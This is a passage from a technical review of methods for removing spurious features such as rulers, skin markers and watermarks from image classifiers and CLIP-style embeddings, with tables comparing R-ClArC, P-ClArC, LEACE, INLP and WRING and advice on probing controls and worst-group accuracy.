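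The artifact condition uses a linear classifier to detect each artifact in the network's activations, and R-ClArC suppresses only the detected artifacts. The combined version requires both a detected artifact and an affected class.

The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Network | Unedited | Every image edited | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
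| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

With both conditions, the loss on clean images is less than a percentage point for all three networks. This shows only that R-ClArC usually leaves clean images unchanged. A method that made no corrections would also achieve this, so the harder test is whether R-ClArC still corrects the images with artifacts.

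### Tests with a reflection on every image

To test this, Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every test image, whatever its diagnosis. The next table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets.

| Network | Unedited | Every image edited | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1% (50.2%) | 45.1% (14.4%) | 59.5% (52.4%) | 46.2% (43.8%) | 50.3% (50.2%) |
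| VGG16 | 20.1% (17.7%) | 56.8% (24.3%) | 47.7% (32.1%) | 27.6% (15.4%) | 27.4% (20.8%) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% (57.1%) | 51.7% (8.5%) | 65.7% (53.0%) | 59.8% (45.1%) | 63.0% (56.3%) |

Reflections sharply reduced accuracy, especially for VGG16, which fell to 20.1%. The class condition recovered the most accuracy overall, between 8 and 28 points. The combined version, which was best on clean images, hardly helped ResNet18 and recovered only 7 points for VGG16.

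Bareeva and colleagues conclude that R-ClArC consistently outperforms the unedited networks in this test, but their accuracy results support this only for the class condition and, barely, the combined version. The artifact condition made ResNet18 worse. Every version also lowered F1 on EfficientNet-B0, which weakens the conclusion for that network. Some of its extra correct answers probably come from predicting the most common class more often.

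The same caution applies to VGG16, where editing every image gave the highest accuracy but a lower F1 than the class condition. None of these results are broken down by diagnosis, so it is unclear whether the networks detected more melanomas.

The test set also contained some real artifacts, probably in 56 images, since accuracy on them moves in steps of 1/56. The combined version left ResNet18's accuracy on these images unchanged at 80.4% and raised VGG16's from 78.6% to 83.9%, but lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 83.9% to 58.9%. Some loss is expected because a plaster beside a nevus had been helping the network classify it correctly. But a 25-point fall in only one network suggests that the edit also damaged that network's representation of the lesion. Conditions protect only the images that R-ClArC leaves unedited, so they can't prevent this kind of damage.

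An experiment with synthetic birds supports this. Bareeva and colleagues trained networks to predict one species whenever a green box appeared. For ResNet18, editing every image raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100% but cut accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. Editing only the images that met the artifact condition gave 97.0% accuracy on images with the box and 97.6% on clean images. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the edit didn't reduce the effect of the box at all, so no condition could help.

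### When the detector fails

If the detector misses an artifact, the image goes through uncorrected and the network makes its original mistake. This seems to have happened often in the reflection test. The reflection detectors had been 91.8% to 98.4% accurate on held-out images with real artifacts. But with VGG16, the artifact condition raised accuracy only from 20.1% to 27.6%, while editing every image raised it to 56.8%.

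If each corrected image gained as much as in the fully edited version, only about a fifth of the images were corrected. The share of the network's attribution that fell on the reflection was 46.3% before editing, 38.6% with the artifact condition and 21.1% with every image edited, which implies that the detector fired on about 30% of the images. These are rough estimates, because the fully edited version also suppressed plasters and markers. But a detector trained on real reflections may well miss pasted ones, and it might also miss reflections from a new clinic's equipment.

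False alarms matter too when artifacts are rare. The skin-marker detector for VGG16 had an accuracy of 96.7%. If it is equally accurate with and without ink, and 2.5% of images have ink, as in ISIC 2019, it would detect about 24 of the 25 inked images in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 975. More than half of the corrections would be applied to images without ink.

Bareeva and colleagues list stricter conditions that they haven't tested, such as correcting only when the artifact contributed to the prediction, or only when a doctor asks for it after seeing a heatmap.

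### Finding artifacts and comparing corrections

P-ClArC and R-ClArC both depend on knowing which images have the artifact. Pahde and colleagues address this with Reveal2Revise, a procedure they published in 2023 and extended in 2025. It looks for unusual patterns in a network's explanations, estimates a direction for each artifact, corrects the network, tests it, and repeats if necessary.

In the extended version, the direction also helps find missing labels. The user ranks all images by their component along it and inspects the top ones that have no artifact label. For rulers in ISIC 2019, the highest-ranked images without a ruler label contained rulers. In P-ClArC, these missing labels contaminate both the direction and the "clean" mean $\bar a_-$.

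To compare corrections, Pahde and colleagues added a black ring to 20% of the melanoma images and trained a ResNet50. Its accuracy was 87% on clean images and 28% when every test image had the ring. The share of other lesions misclassified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. A vision transformer, a newer design, was also vulnerable, with accuracy falling from 81% to 27%.

| Correction of the ResNet50 | What it needs | Accuracy on clean images |
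|---|---|---|
| Penalty on artifact pixels | Masks and further training | 84% |
| Penalty on the artifact's direction (RR-ClArC) | Labels and further training | 86% |
| P-ClArC on every image | Labels | 82% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | Labels and a condition | 87% |

With the ring on every image, the reactive version reached 60%, up from the original 28% but 27 points below its accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC also did less harm here than in the earlier test, probably because it suppressed one artificial artifact instead of three real ones. On clean images of the digestive tract, however, it scored 83%, compared with 97% for the reactive version. On chest X-rays, the figures were 72% and 81%.

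### Whether an artifact can be real evidence

These artifacts are arguably not spurious, because a dermatologist's measuring or circling a lesion is evidence that an expert was worried about it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises this possibility for thick melanomas, which doctors might be more likely to outline because they look more suspicious. Pahde and colleagues distinguish artifacts with no medical meaning, such as watermarks, from skin markers, which have a medical meaning but don't influence the disease.

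In a clinic where doctors only measure worrying lesions, a classifier that uses rulers will be more accurate than one that doesn't. But its predictions will reflect the doctor's opinion, when the purpose is usually to provide a second one. The classifier will also fail in clinics with different habits, such as one that measures every mole. In the surgical-marker test, the ink was unrelated to any doctor's suspicion, and the classifier gave false positives on more than half of the benign nevi.

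A stronger reason to keep rulers is that they show lesion size. Diameter is the D in the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to spot melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), and a photograph doesn't show it directly. *DermDepth* (2026) tested four general-purpose models that estimate depth and scale from a single image. On close-up skin images, they got the three-dimensional shape right but overestimated depth by a factor of 4 to 16. Retraining on skin images corrected the scale, so a model can learn to estimate it without a ruler, but a general-purpose encoder probably won't do so reliably.

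Still, the presence of a ruler and the size it shows are separate information. To determine the size, a classifier has to relate the spacing of the marks to the width of the lesion. A classifier that only detects the ruler picks up the fact that someone chose to measure the lesion, but not its size. The scale-bar unit that Dreyer and colleagues found is evidence that the model detects scale bars, but not that it uses them to measure lesions.

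The size information a ruler provides can be separated from the ruler's presence in the image. *GraphDerm* (2025) detects the ruler, uses its marks to calculate the physical size of a pixel, and gives the classifier that scale as an input. A user could do the same and then paint over the ruler, so that the classifier still has the measurement but not the most obvious sign that someone took it. The size would have to be available for every lesion, because a missing value would reveal that nobody had measured the lesion, and the classifier could use that as a new shortcut.

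### Dermatology foundation models

MONET and PanDerm are foundation models for skin images. Very little seems to have been published on removing ruler, plaster or ink signals from their embeddings. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) scores both models on attributes such as skin type, age and body region. These attributes describe the patient, so the scores don't measure how strongly the embeddings encode artifacts.

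The closest evidence comes from other shared encoders and does not cover rulers or surgical ink. With BiomedCLIP on ISIC images, the text-guided shift by Lu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy, while calibrated projection lowered it. Hufe and colleagues made a CLIP-based skin model less sensitive to misleading text.

Some of the corrections could carry over to a shared encoder more easily than others. Cropping and repainting happen before the image reaches the encoder, so they work with any model, even one available only through an online service. P-ClArC can edit the final embedding, and the penalty on a direction can correct a single probe. The class condition doesn't suit a shared embedding, because it depends on one classifier's prediction and each team's classifier has different classes.

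The artifact condition could work for all the teams at once, but it gives every corrected embedding exactly the same component along $v$, while clean embeddings vary around that value. A neural network trained on the embeddings could use this difference to recognize the corrected images and so learn which lesions had a plaster beside them.

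## Testing whether the feature is gone

Training a classifier to detect plasters from the corrected embeddings tests whether the embeddings still show which lesions had a plaster beside them. Finding out whether a diagnostic classifier still relies on the plasters requires a separate test, because an edit can pass one test and fail the other.

### Predicting the feature on held-out images

On the images used to fit LEACE, the best linear probe for rulers always has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the edit makes the mean embeddings with and without a ruler equal. The same would happen with any encoder, and even with random ruler labels, so this result is not evidence that the edit works on new images.

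He and colleagues show how much this matters in a test on pairs of CelebA attributes. They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across four encoders.

| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

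A probe score slightly above 0.5 can be due to chance. He and colleagues used shuffled labels to estimate how much a score could rise this way when the probe is also given the task label. The margin was 0.023 on CelebA and 0.079 on the chest X-rays, where few images had a tube but no pneumothorax.

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe for the background can also use the bird, so a score well above chance may not mean that the background feature remains. Running the probe separately within each class avoids this problem. A score at chance means only that the type of probe tried could not find the feature.

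An audit should report a probe's accuracy or AUROC as well as its loss. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, point out that a probe can have almost the same loss as guessing and still be right every time. For example, a probe that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for every image has a log loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for guessing, but its accuracy is 100%.

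### Gender in edited word vectors

The best-known case of a feature that survived an attempt to remove it comes from word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its component along the direction they deleted, so the edit was certain to succeed by that measure.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) ran two other tests on the edited vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the original vectors, and clustered them into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, down from 99.9% before the edit. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to predict the original bias, using 1,000 strongly biased words, and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9%, down from 98.3% before the edit.

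After the edit, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Deleting one direction hardly changes the similarity of most pairs of words, so words with the same stereotype stay close together. Photographs with rulers could likewise stay close together after someone deletes a ruler direction.

Gonen and Goldberg chose the most biased words, which are easier to classify. Their result doesn't contradict the guarantee behind LEACE, since the deleted direction came from ten word pairs and the classifier was nonlinear. But it shows why an edit can't be tested by measuring the quantity it sets to zero.

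### Worst-group accuracy and paired images

Worst-group accuracy tests a classifier's behaviour directly, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 unedited vision-language models. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

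The class prompts can introduce the feature. The classes in UrbanCars are urban and country cars, and the word "urban" also describes the background. Sarridis and colleagues therefore used prompts that name types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup".

Moving the threshold between two classes can raise worst-group accuracy, so a higher score doesn't prove that the classifier relies less on the feature. It is more informative to compare two copies of a photograph that differ only in a watermark, because any change in the prediction must come from the watermark. The pruning experiments apply this idea to a whole dataset by pasting an artifact onto every test image.

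Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, turn such pairs into a score that they call steering disparity:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on clean images}-\text{accuracy on watermarked images after the edit}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}-\text{accuracy on watermarked images before the edit}}$$

The score is the share of the accuracy drop that remains after the edit. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and the edit brings it back to 84%, the score is 6/30, or 0.2. A score of 1 means the edit recovered no accuracy, and a higher score means it lowered accuracy further.

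Zaigrajew and colleagues deleted directions from the embeddings of several encoders without changing the classifier. The table shows results for SigLIP with two watermarks, "husky" on cats and "church" on goldfish. Detection is the F1 score for recognizing the watermark from an embedding's component along the direction.

| Source of the direction | Detection, husky | Damage left, husky | Detection, church | Damage left, church |
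|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Main direction of the differences within pairs | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

The direction that was worst at detecting the watermark was the best one to delete. This fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns. A paper that reports only how well its direction detects a feature hasn't shown that deleting the direction helps.

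With image noise, the linear classifier detected the corruption perfectly, but deleting its direction left all the damage in place (a score of 1.1), probably because noise destroys detail that no projection can restore.

Another test is to remove the feature from the images themselves. Dai and Joshi used the masks supplied with Waterbirds to erase the backgrounds, then classified the birds with unedited CLIP. Accuracy rose for both rare groups and fell for waterbirds on water, so CLIP had been using the background. If an edit works, erasing the background should change predictions from the edited embeddings much less. Some change may remain because a bird on a blank background is an unusual picture.

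### When decoding and use come apart

Editing the class prompts can stop a zero-shot classifier from using the image background, but a probe can still decode the background from the image embeddings. This does not affect the edited classifier, but it matters if the encoder is shared, because another team's classifier could still learn to use the background.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a network's activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence models can encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

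The opposite case is a feature that a linear probe can't find but that still affects predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the clusters are equally common and sit at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and that the feature is present in the first and third. The mean is (0, 0) with and without the feature, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. But a classifier that computes a linear score for each quadrant and chooses the highest can identify a point's quadrant, which reveals whether the feature is present.

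Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a classifier's predictions can reveal gender after RLACE has hidden it in BERT embeddings of biographies. Classifiers with four to eight classes, trained to leak gender, could reveal it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions leaked much less. For two-class tasks, they proved that the predicted classes can't reveal more than a linear probe could find, under a simplified model of the classifiers. A linear probe that fails on held-out data is therefore better evidence against leakage in a two-class task than in one with many classes.

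### Comparing the edit with random directions

Any deletion can change a classifier's accuracy, whether or not it removes the intended feature. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a control for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings and measured how well the model could still predict words, which it had done with 94% accuracy before any deletion. As the control, they deleted the same number of random directions instead.

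| Property | Directions deleted | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the first row, nearly all the drop would have happened anyway, because both deletions leave about 30 dimensions. In the last row, a probe could detect the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the model depended on the property.

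"Amnesic Probing" adds a second control, which gives the model the true value of the deleted property and retrains the last step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the damage. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and got a worse result for INLP. For two of three properties, deleting random directions reduced accuracy more than deleting INLP's directions. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 8.7% after INLP and 4.7% after the random deletion. LEACE needed to delete only 41 directions and left accuracy at 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after deleting 41 random ones. That difference can reasonably be attributed to the removal of the property.

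For a spurious feature, the edit should raise worst-group accuracy by more than random deletions do. This is an easy test for an edit that deletes only one direction, because a random direction in 768 dimensions contains on average 1/768 of an embedding's squared length, and deleting it changes almost nothing. A harder control would delete the direction of an unrelated concept, such as photo brightness, that accounts for as much variance as the spurious feature's direction. The random control also needs several trials, because a single random deletion can help by luck, as the random attention heads did in the tests by Gandelsman and colleagues.

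### Group labels used for tuning

A method can avoid group labels during training and still depend on them to choose its settings. The method in *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a network, gives more weight to the images that the network misclassified, and trains again. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation images, it scored 86.7% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 81.1% on that of CelebA. With settings chosen by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, it scored 62.5% and 40.6%. Two other methods that train without group labels lost between 14 and 53 points in the same comparison.

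Very few labels are enough to help. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* did as well with a tenth of the validation set (119 images) as with all of it.

Using group labels to tune or select models is common. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes several methods that train without group labels but use them for tuning, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to select the final model for every method it compares. Using the labels for every method makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what results a user without labels would get. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), many methods that infer the groups did worse than ordinary training on CelebA when they had no group labels for validation.

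These methods retrain a network, but edits to embeddings also have settings, such as the strength, layer, number of directions and prompt wording. SPOT, for example, helped on CelebA only when group labels guided its search.

Knowing how the test set was built can help in the same way. Dai and Joshi present their projection as needing no group labels, but it worked better when its background photographs were more like those used to make Waterbirds. A user with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know which photographs to choose. Yeo and colleagues, whose method needs group labels, handle the problem more openly by also reporting results with labels predicted by CLIP.

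Even a user who has labels may have too few rare images to choose settings or models reliably. Delzer and Bender found this problem when they kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as would happen in practice. They argue that earlier evaluations overestimated robustness because their validation sets contained plenty of rare images.

### Sampling error in the worst group

The worst group is often small, so its accuracy is uncertain. If a classifier gets 74 of 100 images right, the approximate 95% interval extends on either side by

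$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times0.26}{100}}=0.086$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 83%. Halving that margin takes four times as many images.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images can be more precise, but the precision depends on how many predictions changed. Reporting how many predictions the edit corrected and how many it spoiled is usually enough to judge whether it helped. Suppose an edit raises the number of correct answers on 100 images from 65 to 74. If it corrected nine predictions and spoiled none, the 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 15 points. If it corrected 24 and spoiled 15, the interval is about −3 to 21 points, and the edit may have done nothing useful.

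Taking the lowest of several scores also biases the result downward, so part of the worst group's apparent weakness can be chance. If all eight groups in UrbanCars had a true accuracy of 74% and 100 test images each, the lowest measured score would average about 68%.

Resampling the test images gives a confidence interval without a formula. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) does this and reports variances as well as means. When a dataset has several images of each patient, the resampling should draw patients rather than individual images, as He and colleagues did, because images of the same patient aren't independent. Neither approach captures the variation from refitting the edit or retraining the classifier.

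### A protocol for checking a published claim

1. Check that the unedited classifier relied on the feature. Yeo and colleagues left CelebA out of their tests because they found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP there.
2. Find out which images the researchers used to fit the edit, train the probes and test them. Disregard any probe result on the images used for fitting.
3. Look for a nonlinear probe as well as a linear one, with results within each class and a comparison with the unedited embeddings. If the edit changed only the class prompts, skip this step.
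4. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after the edit with the same class prompts, and look for a test on images with the feature added or removed.
5. Compare the gain with the average and spread of several random edits of the same size.
6. List every use of group labels, including the choice of prompts, strength and layer. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those that use group labels in training, those that use them only for validation and those that never use them. Compare the method only with others in its category.
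7. Find the number of test images in the worst group and calculate the interval. If the gain is smaller than the uncertainty, ask how many predictions the edit corrected and how many it spoiled.

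## Damage to useful features and to other biases

An edit that removes its target can still cause other damage. If two features share a direction, deleting one also deletes part of the other. Even if they don't, a classifier that loses one misleading cue may rely more on another. Estimating the spurious direction more accurately reduces the first kind of damage but doesn't prevent the second.

### Features that share directions

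Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who rebuilt embeddings from 50 concepts, measured the first kind of damage on FairFace in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. They used INLP to delete directions for one attribute from CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings, then trained new linear probes for race, gender and age.

| Directions deleted | Race probe | Gender probe | Age probe |
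|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 5 for race | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 for race | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |
| 5 for gender | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 71.5% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 5 for age | 69.6% | 94.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 for age | 30.8% | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| (Guessing) | 14.3% | 50.0% | 11.1% |

Removing the first five directions did little damage to the other attributes. Removing the next five for age barely affected the age probe but cut the gender probe's score from 94.0% to 55.5%, close to guessing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later directions are more entangled with other content. INLP's tendency to delete more than necessary may contribute, since the mean embeddings of nine age groups differ along at most eight directions.

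Badly chosen prompts can cause the same loss. Suppose a user tries to remove gender by projecting out the embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* points out that this also removes "doctor". If the two embeddings are $d+m$ and $d-m$, half their sum is $d$, so the projection removes the shared content $d$ along with the gender part $m$. Projecting out only their difference, $2m$, leaves $d$ intact if $d$ and $m$ are perpendicular. The CelebA prompts that Chuang and colleagues used didn't name a hair colour, but projecting them out would still remove whatever "man" and "woman" have in common.

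### The whac-a-mole effect

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the second kind of damage the whac-a-mole problem, after the arcade game, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, and built the UrbanCars dataset to study it. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object nearby, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars follow the same pattern with country scenes and objects. The two cues are independent, so only 0.25% of the images have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

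They then trained networks with several methods that use labels for the spurious feature, but provided labels only for the background. The table shows the resulting accuracy, calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Extra weight on the worst group | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
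| A separate classifier for each background | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |

All four methods improved accuracy on images where only the background was unusual and reduced it where only the object was. With labels only for the object, the effects were reversed. Accuracy on images where both were unusual rose in every case, so a reader who checked only worst-group accuracy could have missed the new errors.

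The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many training images of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to the test images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures reduced its reliance on texture but increased the watermark's effect to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three images.

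### Why removing a cue can cost accuracy

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a model in which a linear classifier adds up evidence. Each cue counts towards the right answer when it has its usual value and against it otherwise. Suppose the car itself contributes 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. The prediction is correct if the total is positive.

| Image | Total before | Total without the background |
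|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Unusual background | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unusual object | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both unusual | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The edit doesn't change the weight the classifier gives the object. The classifier got images with an unusual object right only because the background outweighed the object, so it misclassifies them once the background cue is removed. The lowest total still rises, from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, and that every group is classified correctly once the valid feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined.

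To test this, Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second cue and removed cues by randomizing them in the training images. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on birds with an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both cues raised it to 98.2%. Linear probes on CLIP also changed in the predicted directions.

In a test with cats, dogs and four artificial cues, some groups that the model predicted would be unaffected lost 8.5 points. The network often failed to recognize the animal in these images and had been relying on the cues to get the right answer. The proof assumes that removing a cue leaves the valid feature intact, but editing an embedding may damage that feature.

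### How projection can increase another bias

Gerych and colleagues describe a different mechanism, which requires no retraining. Projecting out a direction shortens the vector, and cosine similarity divides by the vector's length, so the vector's similarities to the remaining directions grow.

Take a search query such as "a loyal dog" with the embedding $v$, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the embeddings of two breeds, all of length 1. The query's breed bias is $b=v\cdot d_1-v\cdot d_2$. If $P$ projects onto the subspace for backgrounds, deleting that subspace changes the bias to

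$$b'=\frac{b}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}-\frac{Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}$$

The first term is the amplification. If the part of $v$ in the background subspace has length 0.6, the rest has length $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$. When breed and background are unrelated, the second term is zero, so a breed bias of 0.20 becomes 0.20/0.8 = 0.25.

When the concepts overlap, the second term can raise or lower the bias. If the deleted part had contributed 0.08 of the original 0.20, the new bias is (0.20 − 0.08)/0.8 = 0.15. If it had been offsetting the bias by 0.08, the new bias is (0.20 + 0.08)/0.8 = 0.35. In this example, the bias falls only if the deleted part had contributed more than 0.04.

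The amplification depends heavily on how much the edit removes. Deleting a part of length 0.2 increases the remaining similarities by only 2%. Raw text prompts are more of a problem because they share a large offset.

### WRING

The alternative that Gerych and colleagues propose, WRING, keeps the vector's length constant. It rotates the part of the query inside the concept's subspace until the query is equally similar to every group:

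$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w,\qquad w\propto A(A^\top A)^{-1}\mathbf 1$$

The columns of $A$ are the group embeddings, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $w$ has length 1. Suppose "indoors" is (1, 0, 0), "outdoors" is (0, 1, 0) and the query is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projection followed by rescaling gives (0, 0, 1). WRING gives (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which is equally similar to both backgrounds. It keeps the third coordinate at 0.8, so a bias of 0.20 towards an unrelated concept stays at 0.20.

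WRING is equivalent to deleting only the differences between groups and then lengthening the part along $w$, because the vector $w$ is perpendicular to all those differences. In the example, deleting the difference between indoors and outdoors leaves (0.3, 0.3, 0.8), and lengthening the part along $w$ then gives WRING's answer.

WRING doesn't guarantee erasure, because it preserves the length $\lVert Pv\rVert$ along $w$. If someone applied WRING to image embeddings, and images with a ruler had longer components in the subspace than images without one, a linear probe could still detect the ruler.

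### Tests of WRING and projection

Gerych and colleagues tested both edits with three CLIP models on four datasets: faces from FairFace and CelebA, dogs from Spawrious, and fashion products. Each test removed one concept from the queries and measured the bias for another. Bias is how far a group's share of the top-ranked images differs from its share of the dataset. The table gives the remaining bias for the removed concept, with the change in the other concept's bias in brackets.

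| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Projection, text directions | 0.150 (−0.6%) | 0.161 (−0.3%) | 0.162 (+0.6%) |
| Projection, image directions | 0.048 (+26.7%) | 0.047 (+20.8%) | 0.040 (+5.3%) |
| WRING, text directions | 0.152 (−0.8%) | 0.158 (+1.0%) | 0.153 (+0.3%) |
| WRING, image directions | 0.048 (+0.4%) | 0.045 (−1.5%) | 0.044 (+1.6%) |

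With image directions, both edits removed about 70% of the target bias, but projection increased the other bias much more. The increases had a spread of 16 to 21 points for each model. The largest changes were in gender bias on CelebA after projection removed race, where the race labels were CLIP's own predictions.

These results don't confirm the amplification argument, though. The edit changes only the query, so the shorter length multiplies that query's similarity to every image by the same factor. This scaling doesn't change the ranking or any measure based on the top results, so the increases must come from the second term, the overlap between concepts.

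A likely cause is that the image directions were mean embeddings, which also contain what all the groups share. Projection deletes that shared content, whereas WRING keeps it. For the text directions, Gerych and colleagues first subtracted neutral prompts, and projection then hardly changed the other bias, though it didn't reduce the target bias much either. Deleting only the differences between the image means might therefore work about as well as WRING, but they didn't include that edit in their comparison.

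WRING's advantage over projection was also small in classification. On a CelebA hair-colour task, removing gender raised worst-group accuracy across genders from 72.8% to 78.9% with projection and to 80.6% with WRING. The 1.7-point gap between the methods amounts to three images if the smallest group has 180. Removing gender also lowered worst-group accuracy for groups defined by age, skin tone or nose shape, by 1.1 to 2.3 points with projection and 0.7 to 1.8 with WRING.

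WRING did not always preserve usefulness either. After it used image directions to remove colour from the LAION-trained model, accuracy at retrieving tops from the fashion dataset fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 77% after projection.

### When the amplification matters

The scale factor can still affect results in other settings:

- In a zero-shot classifier, rescaling favours the class whose prompt lost the most, as with the landbird prompt earlier.
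- A search may return every image above a fixed similarity. With a threshold of 0.25, an image whose remaining dot product with the query is 0.21 would now score 0.26 and be included.
- CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. If two prompts differ by 0.02, the odds between them are 7.4 to 1. Multiplying both similarities by 1.25 raises the odds to 12.2 to 1 without changing the predicted class.
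- If the edit applies to images, each image has its own factor. Suppose two photographs have a dot product of 0.20 with a prompt after the edit, but one lost a background part of length 0.6 and the other lost nothing. Rescaling gives them scores of 0.25 and 0.20, so the ranking now depends on the background that the edit was supposed to remove.

Leaving the edited vectors at their new lengths avoids the amplification in all four cases, but doesn't help with overlapping concepts.

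### Losses on general benchmarks

An edit meant for photographs of people can also affect a classifier of animals or furniture. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, applied the prompt-based projection from Chuang and colleagues and measured accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also measured how often retrieval on Flickr photographs returned a correct match among the top five results.

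| Model | Attribute removed | ImageNet accuracy | Captions found from images | Images found from captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 68.3% | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gender | 65.1% | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Age | 66.4% | 94.1% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Race | 67.0% | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 63.4% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | Gender | 60.4% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | Age | 61.1% | 92.0% | 82.2% |
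| ViT-B/32 | Race | 61.8% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

Removing gender lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points, although few of its classes relate to gender. The gender prompts probably share content with ordinary class prompts. The edit didn't reliably reduce bias either. With ViT-B/16, gender skew in retrieval fell from 0.218 to 0.161 on FairFace but rose from 0.114 to 0.179 on UTKFace, another face dataset. Removing age increased age skew on both datasets.

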